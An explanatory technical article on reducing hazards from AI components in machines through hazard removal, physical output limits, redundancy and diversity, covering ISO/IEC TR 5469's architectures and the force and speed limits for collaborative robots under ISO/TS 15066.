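# Physical output limits, redundancy and diversity as ways to remove or reduce hazards in AI systems

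## Hazards, limits and redundancy in systems that contain AI

Physical output limits, redundancy and diversity are engineering measures that keep a system safe when one of its parts does the wrong thing. Engineers used them in fuses, speed governors and second brake circuits long before machine learning. They have become important again because more and more machines take their commands from an AI component, a part whose behaviour is learned from data rather than programmed as rules. Such a part may steer a car, set the force of a robot's grip or choose a dose of insulin, and nobody knows how to build one that never errs. A designer can try to lower the error rate, but can also reduce the hazard without changing the model, by changing the system around it so that a bad command does little damage or another component catches it.

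### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems that must work correctly for a machine to be safe. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that applies the field's ideas to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. In these documents, harm means injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

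A robot gripper at a packing station might use a neural network to set how hard it squeezes each item, based on a camera image. The closing jaws are a hazard even when the network makes no mistakes. The harm is a crushed finger, and the risk depends on how often fingers get between the jaws and how badly the jaws can hurt them.

The network is the gripper's AI component, while the system also includes the camera, motor, jaws, power supply and stop button. Only the system can injure anyone. If the network picks a wrong force once in a hundred grips, the error is a nuisance with foam jaws but a serious matter with steel ones. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) applies the same reasoning to cost, describing how designers decide what accuracy to demand of a learned component by weighing the cost of more data, the errors that remain, and the cost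 of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the design.

### Removal before protection

ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machinery design, sets a fixed order for three ways to reduce risk. The first is inherently safe design, which means removing the hazard or making it too weak to injure anyone. The second is safeguards such as fences and automatic stops, and the third is information for users. TR 5469 gives nearly the same list and attributes it to the IEC 61508 series.

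Removing a hazard ranks above guarding against it, and guarding ranks above warning about it, because each step down depends on more things going right afterwards. If the designer replaces a gripper's jaws with a suction cup, no finger can be crushed between jaws, whatever the network commands or the state of the sensors. A light curtain that stops the arm when a hand crosses it has to detect the hand, the wiring has to carry the signal, and nobody can have bypassed the curtain to keep the line moving. A warning sign works only if people read, remember and obey it. Removing one hazard can also create another, since a suction cup can drop a box on somebody's foot. IEC 61508 therefore treats risk control as a loop, in which designers assess and reduce the risk, then assess again, until the remaining risk is tolerable.

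Functional safety belongs to the middle step of risk reduction, between inherently safe design and user information, and TR 5469 covers only that step. It offers no method for AI technology in the other two. A designer who removes a hazard has little need for such a method, because the argument that the system is safe then does not involve the model.

Often the gripper's jaws cannot be removed, and the designer can only limit what they do. Suppose they must never squeeze harder than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram load. A small motor that stalls at 100 newtons is a physical output limit, because the jaws cannot exceed that force even if the network commands 1,000. The designer could instead use a motor capable of 1,000 newtons, with a few lines of code that read a force sensor and cut the current at 100. This software limit holds only while the code and its inputs are correct.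 If the sensor reads half the true force, the jaws reach 200 newtons before the code reacts. If the program hangs with the current on, they can reach 1,000. The small motor, however, cannot hold an item that needs 150 newtons.

Some writers on AI safety call a control "intrinsic" when it is inside the model, such as training that makes a language model refuse dangerous requests. In machinery safety, by contrast, inherently safe design changes the machine, so it protects people just as well when the model is bad.

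### Random and systematic failures

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. Diversity means differences between those components, which designers introduce to make them less likely to fail together. A system of two identical computers running identical software has redundancy but no diversity.

How much such a pair helps depends on the kind of failure. A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance and affects identical units at different times. If each of two units fails on one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. TR 5469 uses the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure, which is one that follows deterministically from some cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or similar factors. If both units contain the same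 flaw, and the conditions that trigger it occur on one day in 1,000, both fail together on one day in 1,000 and the second unit gives no protection against it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because one cause makes several components fail.

When safety functions were pure hardware, engineers worried mainly about random failures. As software took over those functions, their concern shifted towards systematic failures, and machine learning shifts it further. TR 5469 notes that many trained networks are deterministic in use, although their outputs can look random. For such a network, an error rate of one per cent means that about one image in a hundred, in the mix the testers used, is of a kind the network gets wrong. The network and every copy of it will get that image wrong every time. This is slightly less true of language models that pick their words partly at random, but all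 copies of a model still share the tendencies that training gave them.

The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. Three copies of that classifier, shown a husky in a snowfield, would probably all label it a bear. Copies also share errors caused by gaps in the training data, wrong labels, and the tendency of statistical learning to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. All these causes are already present when the component goes into service. The chips that run the network can still fail at random, and a second identical computer remains a good remedy for that.

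The husky counts as a failure under the functional safety definition, though some engineers would hesitate to call it one because nothing broke. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft of TR 5469, defines a failure as a unit losing its ability to perform its function, or operating in any way other than the required one. The car industry covers different kinds of failure in separate standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers systematic faults and random hardware faults, while ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies for vehicles with complex sensors such as cameras or radar. These are shortcomings in performance or in the specification that lead to dangerous behaviour under certain triggering conditions, even when every part is working. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI and is used alongside the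 other two. When engineers choose redundancy, they can treat a functional insufficiency like any systematic failure, because identical copies repeat it.

### Why learned components call for measures outside the model

Conventional safety engineering starts from a written specification. Engineers list what the component must do, trace each requirement to a part of the design, and test it. For a learned component, the training data serve as the specification, and the National Academies conclude that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels, and some learning algorithms have trouble meeting it.

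Testing cannot cover every input an AI system might receive. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 different values, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of those images are noise that no camera will ever produce, but no one can specify exactly which ones a camera will produce. In ordinary software, the structure of the program matches the structure of the problem to some degree, so testers can cover a great deal with a few well-chosen cases. Most data-driven AI lacks that match, according to TR 5469. Mathematical proof helps only in limited cases. The National Academies found that the formal methods for certifying robustness apply to narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks.

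In a conventional design, engineers address each identified risk with its own countermeasure, and they usually keep the countermeasures separate so that they can check each one by itself. With a neural network, adding training images to fix one dangerous error may change how the network handles another, so engineers cannot test the two fixes separately. Limiting force physically, with a motor that stalls at 100 newtons, does not affect the network, and a technician can check the limit in an afternoon with a force gauge.

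Sources differ in how much they emphasise improving the model over changing the system around it. TR 5469 favours an architecture that tolerates a failure without losing its safety properties over better AI quality alone. The National Academies judge that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events, and they call for redesigned components with verified accuracy throughout their intended operating conditions. Developing such components requires research, whereas a designer who has to install a gripper this year can limit its force by changing the motor.

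TR 5469 also gives designers a reason to keep AI out of the safety function, which is the part of the system that brings about or maintains a safe state. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I fits existing functional safety standards, Class II fits them with additional methods, and Class III had no known adequate methods when the report appeared. The report makes no recommendations for a Class III component that carries out a safety function or can affect one, even indirectly. If the designer separates a component so well that it has no effect on the safety function, ordinary functional safety methods apply whatever its class, and the component may even keep learning in service.

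In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article for KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardization, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer criticized the draft report for classifying technologies by their fit with safety standards and not by any feature of the technology. They found this odd because the report started from the premise that those standards did not yet address AI. They also pointed out that the levels of use ignored the actual risk from the whole system. The published version still defines the classes by fit with standards, so Class III partly reflects the state of standardization, and a harmless machine may contain a Class III component.

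### The three patterns of ISO/IEC TR 5469

For systems that do contain a learned component, TR 5469 describes three architectures.

**A non-AI backup** takes over when a monitor detects trouble in the AI component's inputs, outputs or internal state. The backup is either a simpler function without AI or a null action, such as switching the power off. A gripper, for example, might fall back on one fixed, gentle force. Switching the power off is not always safe, because jaws with certain gearings stay clamped without power and can trap a finger. The safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm, would then be open jaws, unless they hold a heavy item above a person. The weak point of this pattern is detection, because classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong output with high confidence. A machine with momentum must also switch to the backup early enough to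 reach the safe state in time.

**A supervisor with limits** is a separate function that keeps the component's commands inside a safe envelope, the set of commands or system states that the designer has judged safe. Within the envelope, the component can issue any command. Engineers sometimes call this arrangement a safety cage. The supervisor doesn't have to detect that the network has gone wrong, because it checks only where a command would lead. But the envelope has to be worked out, either beforehand or while the system runs, and TR 5469 cautions that simple limits can restrict a component so heavily that it merely imitates the limiter.

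In **redundancy with a voter**, several learned components do the same job and a voter combines their outputs into one. If three networks output grip forces of 20, 25 and 90 newtons, a voter that takes the middle value passes on 25. This works as long as the networks do not make the same mistake, so TR 5469 couples redundancy with diversity, for instance in training data, development teams or sensors.

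The published report lets designers choose among the patterns or combine them, and states that one is sufficient. The late 2022 draft, as Egawa and Mariani outlined it, was stricter and called for redundant learned components only where neither a backup nor known limits existed. That order made sense because a backup or supervisor can be built entirely from parts that engineers know how to specify and test, whereas a vote among networks depends entirely on learned behaviour. If a monitor is itself a learned model, the designer has to show how independent it is of the component it monitors.

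All three patterns belong to the middle step of risk reduction. None of them removes a hazard or requires the hardware to be too weak to injure someone.

### The standing of the report and its successor

TR 5469 is a technical report and is not binding. Nemko, a certification company, describes it as guidance and good practice without mandatory requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further, but progress has been slow. ISO lists the original project for a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, as deleted on 6 May 2024 (stage code 20.98). A plan for three parts replaced it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's entry for part 1, describes requirements to be used with the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 is to contain guidance and part 3 examples of application.

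The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early stage, and further rounds are possible before publication. For a webinar on 30 June 2026, the functional safety firm Reynolds & Moore still described TS 22440 as a draft whose content might change. Exida, another company in the field, is more doubtful. In an undated talk abstract, it describes the path as longer than first expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial ones remain undiscovered.

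## Choosing between removing a hazard, limiting it and adding redundancy

The three patterns in TR 5469 all take a hazard as given and add something to contain it. A designer who has not yet settled the layout of the machine has more freedom than that. One way to use it is to follow each path to harm, meaning each chain of events that leads from an output of the AI component to an injury, and to try the measures that depend on the least before those that depend on more:

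1. List every path by which an output can cause harm, including paths through a person who reads the output and acts on it.
2. On each path, assume the worst output the component can produce, at the worst moment.
3. Ask whether a change of design can remove the path.
4. If not, ask whether hardware, or failing that simple code, can cap the output below the level that injures.
5. If not, look for a safe state that the system can reach in time, or a backup without AI.
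6. Use redundant AI components only for the paths that are left.

The packing-station gripper has at least two such paths. It can crush a finger by squeezing too hard, in which case the worst output is full force. It can also drop a box on someone's foot by letting go, in which case the worst output is zero force. A weak motor addresses only the first hazard. For the second, the designer could run the arm just above the conveyor, so that a released box would drop only a few centimetres onto it. Neither measure requires an estimate of how often the network errs.

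Designers have reason to assume the worst output even from a component that is right 99 times in 100, because nobody can list its likely errors. Hazard analysis normally starts from the ways each part can fail, and for a learned component that knowledge is usually missing, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the British nuclear regulator. The possible outputs are often much easier to list. For example, a network might control the flow into a tank by sending a valve a 16-bit number, from 0 to 65,535, where 65,535 means 100 litres a minute. Code that replaces anything above 40,000 with 40,000 limits the flow to about 61 litres a minute, and a mechanical stop on the valve can do the same without the code. If the overflow pipe can carry away 70 litres a minute, the tank cannot flood, and the designer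 does not need to know what the network has learned.

Limiting outputs to safe ranges is harder when a system has several outputs, because every combination within those ranges has to be safe. Ten settings with ten values each have ten billion combinations. The timing of outputs also matters. Adelard warns that learned controllers can be oversensitive to noise and start to oscillate, and a valve that keeps slamming open and shut may damage a pipe even if it stays within its permitted range.

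Passing the test does not by itself justify using AI, since a random number generator wired to the same capped valve would also pass. Under British safety regulation, risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, so the designer must also show that the AI component is preferable to a conventional one. When it isn't, the simplest way to remove the hazard is to leave the AI out.

### Removing the path

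Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a driverless shuttle bus. On an ordinary street it has to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, which takes learned perception. It does not need a sophisticated AI-based perception system if it runs on a dedicated, isolated track. It still has to know its position and stop at the right place, but markers along the track can help. The time to make this choice is when first deciding what the shuttle is for, because switching to a track is much more expensive once a city has bought buses for mixed traffic.

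The track avoids the kind of difficulty that led to a fatal collision in Arizona in 2018. An experimental Uber car detected a woman walking her bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never worked out where she was heading. Developers now have better ways to combine sensor data, though Bloomfield and Rushby write that nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for these methods. The shuttle on its track does not need that assurance, as long as the fence keeps people out.

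The same approach works for experiments. No vehicle finished the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, an off-road race for driverless vehicles. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, observes that developers can test road vehicles in areas closed to people, where a controlled boundary prevents even a badly behaved vehicle from doing harm. Aircraft are harder to contain because one that gets into trouble may come down tens of kilometres away.

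In an industrial plant, the hazard to remove may be a data connection that lets an AI system send commands to equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, encourages designs in which the plant pushes its data out to the AI and the AI has no persistent access to the control network. The strictest form is a link whose hardware can carry data only out of the plant. An AI system receiving that data can still warn that a generator is likely to fail within 30 days, but it cannot send the generator a command, even if an attacker has taken over the AI. A firewall that blocks incoming traffic gives weaker protection because it is a software limit and depends on correct configuration.

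The one-way link does not block the path through the control room, where operators act on the forecasts, so a wrong forecast can still lead to a wrong action. In the generator case, one likely result is that the plant replaces a good part too early. A missed failure should leave the plant no worse off than before it had the AI, but only if the staff have kept up their own inspections. CISA warns that people who rely too heavily on AI may miss critical information when the AI does. The designer therefore has to include the operator in the list of paths and ask what else the operator can check, such as a separate temperature gauge.

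### When a limit can work

An output limit helps far more with preventing an aircraft stall than with treating sepsis, though mistakes in either are dangerous. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Engineers can determine the angle at which this happens for a given wing and flight condition, and sensors can measure the current angle continuously. A limiter between the flight controller and the control surfaces can therefore restrict any command that would raise the nose too far. The limiter needs working sensors, but it does not need information about the aircraft's destination or the reason for the climb.

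In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure, and a learned model might recommend the doses. According to the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, the medical community has yet to define the optimum treatment. Suppose patients need anything from 1 to 10 units of a drug. A check that rejects doses above 10 will stop an order for 100, but it will allow an order of 8 units for a patient who needs 2, because another patient may need 8. Lowering the cap to 5 would give the first patient some protection but undertreat the second. A cap also doesn't prevent doses that are too small.

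The stall limiter works because engineers can specify where the danger begins without knowing the right command. In the sepsis case, the danger is the difference between the dose given and the dose the patient needed. Any check that measured this difference would have to calculate the right dose, so the hospital could use the check instead of the model. Whether a limit works depends more on the hazard than on the industry. The stall limiter would not stop an aircraft from flying into a mountain, and in the hospital a maximum dose is a good defence against a misplaced decimal point.

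A limiter also needs a way to measure how close the system is to the point where danger begins. Conventional navigation equipment can stop a drone at the boundary of its permitted airspace. The rule that a self-driving car must not hit anyone is equally clear, but a guard that enforces it has to detect where everyone is. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers face a trade-off between guards without AI, which engineers can verify but intervene crudely, and guards with learned perception, which intervene more gracefully but cannot be fully verified.

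In some tasks, the designer can test each output before anyone uses it. If a model proposes the shape of a bracket, conventional software can calculate whether the bracket will break. Adelard notes that such a system may be justifiable even with a very high failure rate, since the engineers need only one good design and can discard the rest. To test sepsis doses this way, the hospital would need a simulation of the patient accurate enough to distinguish a dose of 2 from a dose of 8.

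### Safe states, backups and redundant AI

If neither removing the hazard nor limiting it is enough, the system needs a safe state it can reach, and the time this takes depends on the machine. According to the University of York, a self-driving car may have to keep working for only a few tens of seconds while it slows down and pulls over, whereas a ship may have to keep working for several days to reach port. The ship could also stay where it is and wait for rescue. A backup for the car can be very simple, but one that brings a ship to port has to do much of the ship's normal work.

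A conventional backup is often unavailable because, as Adelard argues, the designer would normally have used ordinary software from the start if it could do the job. The AI system is therefore likely to hand over to a person. CISA asks operators of critical infrastructure to keep the ability to return to traditional automation or manual control, but warns that people lose manual skills when AI does the work. People who serve as the backup need regular practice, which costs money every year.

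Nuclear power stations use several layers of control, arranged so that the last one rarely has to act. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system brings it back within bounds while it keeps running, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. If the plant drifted out of bounds ten times a year and the limitation system corrected nine of those cases, the operators would face one emergency shutdown a year instead of ten. The safety argument still depends on the shutdown system, which engineers have verified to a much higher standard. These layers all use traditional software, but Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, with a second AI system as the middle layer.

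One example is a self-driving car approaching a cardboard box on the road. The main AI recognises the box and prepares to drive over it, but the simple emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car hard. A second AI system, built to be more cautious than the main one, could have changed lanes earlier and made the braking unnecessary. Using redundant AI this way makes the crude emergency brake tolerable, and nobody has to prove that the two AI systems fail independently.

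Using redundant AI as the main protection is a much bolder step. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the two systems' failure rates, because no feasible test can establish that the systems fail independently, and some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Designers therefore have good reason to try everything else first. Redundancy can still help, and for a car in mixed traffic, where removal and simple limits cover only some of the paths to harm, a designer may have little else to add.

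### Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469

Any such procedure requires knowing what the AI component outputs and where that output goes. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, argues that TR 5469 misdescribes an important class of systems. The report describes AI capability as often coming from a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which draws inferences from the model. It compares the algorithm to a software library and says that existing functional safety principles can often be applied to it. Ladkin reads this as treating the model as an oracle and the algorithm as a conventional program that queries it.

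Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a learned component adjusts how a vehicle responds. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its control system, partly so that the pilot could fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. In Ladkin's general diagram of such a system, the learned component is the controller. It sends commands straight to the actuators, with no conventional program in between, so a wrong output moves the vehicle. He concludes that any safety function has to go between the controller and the actuators, and that TR 5469 does not adequately cover such systems.

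TR 5469 mentions prediction only as an example, as Ladkin acknowledges. This weakens his claim that there is an irreconcilable difference between its algorithm, which outputs a prediction, and a controller, which outputs commands. The supervisor pattern in TR 5469 also puts a separate function where he wants one. But he is right that a designer who thinks of the AI as an adviser may overlook the paths on which it acts directly. For an adaptive controller, the worst output in step 2 is the worst actuator command, and the designer has to check what the hardware will do with it.

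### What each choice costs

Removing a hazard usually makes the system less useful. Limiting it adds some expense and complexity, and adding redundancy adds more. Adelard observes that a system with tighter bounds is easier to monitor but loses some of the benefit of using AI. Monitors and backups preserve more of that benefit, but they can fail in new ways and raise false alarms. They also affect the component they protect. For example, a self-driving car may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre because it would set off the emergency brake.

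Of the three options, redundant AI adds the most complexity. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, cautions that adding AI makes a system more complex, which can harm its integrity, especially when engineers have to modify it later. If a system uses three networks instead of one, engineers have to retest all three after a change in the sensors. The table compares typical costs, but those of a particular project may differ. For instance, a new track for a shuttle costs far more than a one-way data link.

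| Choice | Usefulness | Money | Complexity | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the path | Loses whatever the path made possible, such as door-to-door travel or automatic adjustment of a plant | Low to very high; cheapest early in the design | Usually falls | None from the removal itself |
| Cap the output | Loses harmless commands above the cap | Often low for hardware; higher if engineers must work out a safe range for many outputs | Low for hardware; higher for code that relies on sensors | No stops from a fixed cap, but it blocks strong commands even when nobody is in danger |
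| Safe state or backup without AI | Full until the backup takes over, then reduced or nil | A second system or trained staff, plus lost output at each stop | Moderate to high, because of the monitor and the handover | Can be frequent if the monitor is crude |
| Redundant AI components | Largely preserved | Extra models, data, computers and perhaps sensors, with repeated testing | Highest | Possible whenever the components disagree; fewer if they spare a cruder backup from acting |

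## Limiting force and energy in robots

A gripper motor that stalls at 100 newtons limits how hard the jaws can squeeze. The robot's arm is harder to limit, because the force of a collision depends on the arm's mass and speed as well as its motors. An arm that can push with only 50 newtons may still hit a person with several hundred. Designers therefore start with how much force a person's body can tolerate and work out how fast the arm may move.

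### Transient contact and clamping

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, distinguishes two kinds of contact. In a transient contact, the robot bumps into a body part that is free to recoil. In clamping, which the specification calls "quasi-static contact", the robot traps the body part against something fixed, such as a table, and keeps pressing. A bump often leads to clamping, as when an arm knocks a hand aside and then pins it to the edge of a shelf. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the specification counts a contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second. It permits at least twice as much force in a transient contact as in clamping, because human tissue tolerates short loads better than long ones. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance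 Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the clamping limit for the chest as 140 newtons, so a bump may reach 280.

These limits aim to keep contact below the onset of pain, well short of injury. Early research on robot impacts borrowed injury measures from car crash testing, such as the Head Injury Criterion. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger report in *Requirements for Safe Robots* that two 2004 papers entered acceleration in metres per second squared, though the criterion uses multiples of gravity. The criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so this error makes the result about 300 times too high. Pain is easier to study than injury because researchers can press on volunteers until it hurts but cannot injure them.

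Sources disagree about where the pain limits came from. Zanella and colleagues trace them to recommendations by German accident insurers and to a University of Mainz study of 100 healthy adults, which measured how much slow pressure causes pain at 29 places on the body. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, write that the limits rest on a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on human subjects. The bibliography of ISO/TS 15066 lists both the Mainz study and the insurers' recommendations, so this criticism seems too broad for slow contact. It is stronger for impacts, because the Mainz study did not test them and the specification's impact limits are multiples of its limits for slow contact.

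Between 2015 and 2019, the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF tested over 100 volunteers, striking some with a pendulum and slowly pinching some with a device. The resulting limits for a transient contact include 110 newtons at the breastbone and 250 newtons at the back of the hand. The researchers considered blows to the neck muscle too dangerous, so they estimated that limit from data on a jaw muscle.

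ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. ISO (2025) incorporated most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2, with the contact limits in Annex M and the methods for validating them in Annex N. Both annexes are informative, meaning they give guidance rather than set requirements. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" because developers can verify only an application as collaborative. The standard applies to workplaces that employ adults and keep the public out, so its limits give little guidance on robots used around children at home.

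According to Zanella and colleagues, the limits moved into Annex M unchanged. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), describes an aim of putting verified limits into Part 2. If the limits are unchanged, the newer measurements have not yet replaced them.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

Engineers model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the part of the robot that takes part in the blow, the other is the body part, and the spring is the tissue that the blow squeezes. When the robot arrives, the tissue compresses and the body part speeds up while the robot slows down. The force peaks at the moment when both move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum fixes that common speed, and the kinetic energy that has gone missing by then, ½μv², is stored in the tissue. A spring of stiffness k under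 a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v × √(μk), with μ = 1 / (1/m + 1/M)

Here v is the relative speed at contact, m the effective mass of the body part, M that of the robot, and μ the reduced mass. Zanella and colleagues point out that the derivation in ISO/TS 15066 assumes a collision with no bounce, though real impacts usually involve some. The assumption is unnecessary because nothing that happens after the peak affects the result.

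The table shows the formula's results for a robot with an effective mass of 12 kg. For clamping, the calculation uses the 140-newton limit and assumes the trapped body part cannot move, so μ equals the robot's effective mass.

| | Chest | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass of the body part | 40 kg | 0.6 kg |
| Stiffness | 25 N/mm | 75 N/mm |
| Reduced mass | 9.2 kg | 0.57 kg |
| Top speed, free to recoil (280 N) | 0.58 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
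| Top speed, clamped (140 N) | 0.26 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

The chest values come from ISO/TS 15066 and remain current if Annex M repeats them. Inmotion's *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits*, a vendor's reference page, confirms the stiffness of the hand. The hand's mass of 0.6 kg is an assumption that needs checking against the standard, because doubling it to 1.2 kg lowers the top speed from 1.35 to 0.98 metres per second. A body part's effective mass can differ greatly from its actual mass. The specification gives the forearm 2 kg, although it weighs about 1.4 kg, because the upper arm moves with it. It gives the thigh 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil.

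A robot may hit a free hand at a higher speed than the chest, even though the hand is more delicate. At the force limit, the tissue of the hand stores only about half a joule, against 1.6 joules for the chest. But the hand is so light that it moves out of the way. At 1.35 metres per second the robot has 11 joules of kinetic energy, and only about a twentieth of that goes into squeezing the hand before the two move together. If the hand is lying on a table, it can't move away, and the robot's speed limit for the hand falls below that for the chest.

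Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the trapped part as immovable. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for clamping but leaves the masses in the formula unchanged, which would allow 0.68 metres per second for the hand. Assessors can also read the force limit in two ways. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies a limit of 280 newtons to the first half-second of a clamping contact and 140 only after that. On this reading, the clamped speeds in the table would double, provided the robot then reduces its force to 140 newtons or less.

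The Fraunhofer measurements for the breastbone, 110 newtons and about 26 newtons per millimetre, lower the chest speed from 0.58 to 0.23 metres per second. Those for the back of the hand, 250 newtons and 48 newtons per millimetre, raise the hand speed to about 1.5 metres per second. Both speeds are approximate because real tissue is soft at first and stiffens as it compresses. Still, a designer who relies on the standard's chest value is using a speed more than twice as high as the measurements support.

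Because v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, slowing the robot does not limit the force that comes from the person's own movement. In the model, a person who walks into a stationary 12-kilogram arm at one metre per second experiences a force of 480 newtons on the chest.

### Payload, posture and sharp tools

ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 12 kg. If the load grows to 10 kg, the effective mass rises to 20 kg and the allowed speed for contact with the chest falls from 0.58 to 0.48 metres per second. The allowed speed for a free hand hardly changes, because the hand's small mass largely determines the result. For a clamped hand, the allowed speed drops from 0.15 to 0.11 metres per second.

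The half-mass rule is crude because the mass a person feels depends on the robot's posture and the direction of the blow. An arm stretched out straight gives way easily when pushed sideways but very little when pushed along its length. Engineers can calculate this effective mass for a given point and direction from the robot's geometry and the inertia of its links. Zanella and colleagues review experiments in which the rule was often too cautious, which reduces productivity, and in some postures not cautious enough. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that heavy robots using the rule exceed the permitted forces, and that the method suits only blunt shapes. A robot with more joints than a task needs can do the task in a posture with a low effective mass.

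With a sharp tool, a robot reaches the limit on pressure before the limit on total force. According to DGUV (2019), the permissible force for small contact areas is the permissible pressure multiplied by the area. Suppose the permissible pressure is 200 newtons per square centimetre and a screwdriver tip touches the chest over a tenth of a square centimetre. The permissible force is then 20 newtons, and the robot's top speed falls from 0.58 to 0.04 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues note that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, though this can hold only until the limit on total force is reached.

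At a safety conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asked whether an application is acceptable if the robot is too weak to hurt anyone but is handling a knife (Control Design, *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*). By the arithmetic above, slowing the robot is seldom practical. A sheath that covers the blade whenever the arm is moving between cuts would reduce the risk more.

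### Motors, gears, springs and sensors

Designers can keep an arm within these limits in several ways, which limit different quantities. A small motor limits the sustained force an arm can apply but not the force of an impact, because it can still bring a heavy arm up to speed given enough time and distance. Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 therefore defines a Class I robot by mass and speed as well as force. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the maximums as 10 kg for the moving parts, 250 millimetres per second and 50 newtons. The manufacturer has to judge all three by what the robot could do with no safety function working. At full speed, a Class I robot that counts as 5 kg under the half-mass rule would hit the chest with about 83 newtons, which is more than its motors can exert but far below 280 newtons.

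Because the hardware of a Class I robot is already so weak, the standard accepts simpler safety functions, which may use a single channel without monitoring. Ferraro and colleagues warn that these functions can be inadequate when someone fits a dangerous tool to such a robot. The company that builds the application then needs a more reliable stop function than the robot provides, and may have to add an external one.

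Gearing affects both how hard a robot arm can push and how hard it hits. A 100:1 gearbox turns a motor torque of 0.5 newton-metres into 50 newton-metres at the joint, enough to push with 100 newtons at the end of a half-metre arm. It also multiplies the rotor's inertia by 100 squared, so a rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg m² acts like an extra 4 kg at the end of the arm. With a 10:1 gearbox, the same rotor adds only 0.04 kg, but the arm can push with no more than 10 newtons. To lift the same load, it would need a motor with ten times the torque, which is bigger and heavier.

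A spring between the gearbox and the arm lets the arm give way in a collision before the person feels the rotor's inertia. The spring softens the first blow but does not limit a sustained push, because the motor can keep winding it. A wound spring can also release its energy suddenly. Some robots imitate springs in code instead of using physical ones, a technique called impedance control. This is a software limit, because it makes a stiff arm feel soft only while the code works.

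A slip clutch limits the torque a motor can apply to a joint, whatever the controller commands, but the force this allows depends on the distance from the joint. A shoulder clutch set to 50 newton-metres allows 100 newtons at half a metre and 500 newtons at ten centimetres, where a hand might get caught. If gravity adds 40 newton-metres from the weight of the arm and its load, the total downward torque can reach 90 newton-metres, or 180 newtons at half a metre. For a Class I robot, the standard requires manufacturers to measure the downward clamping force as well as the sideways one.

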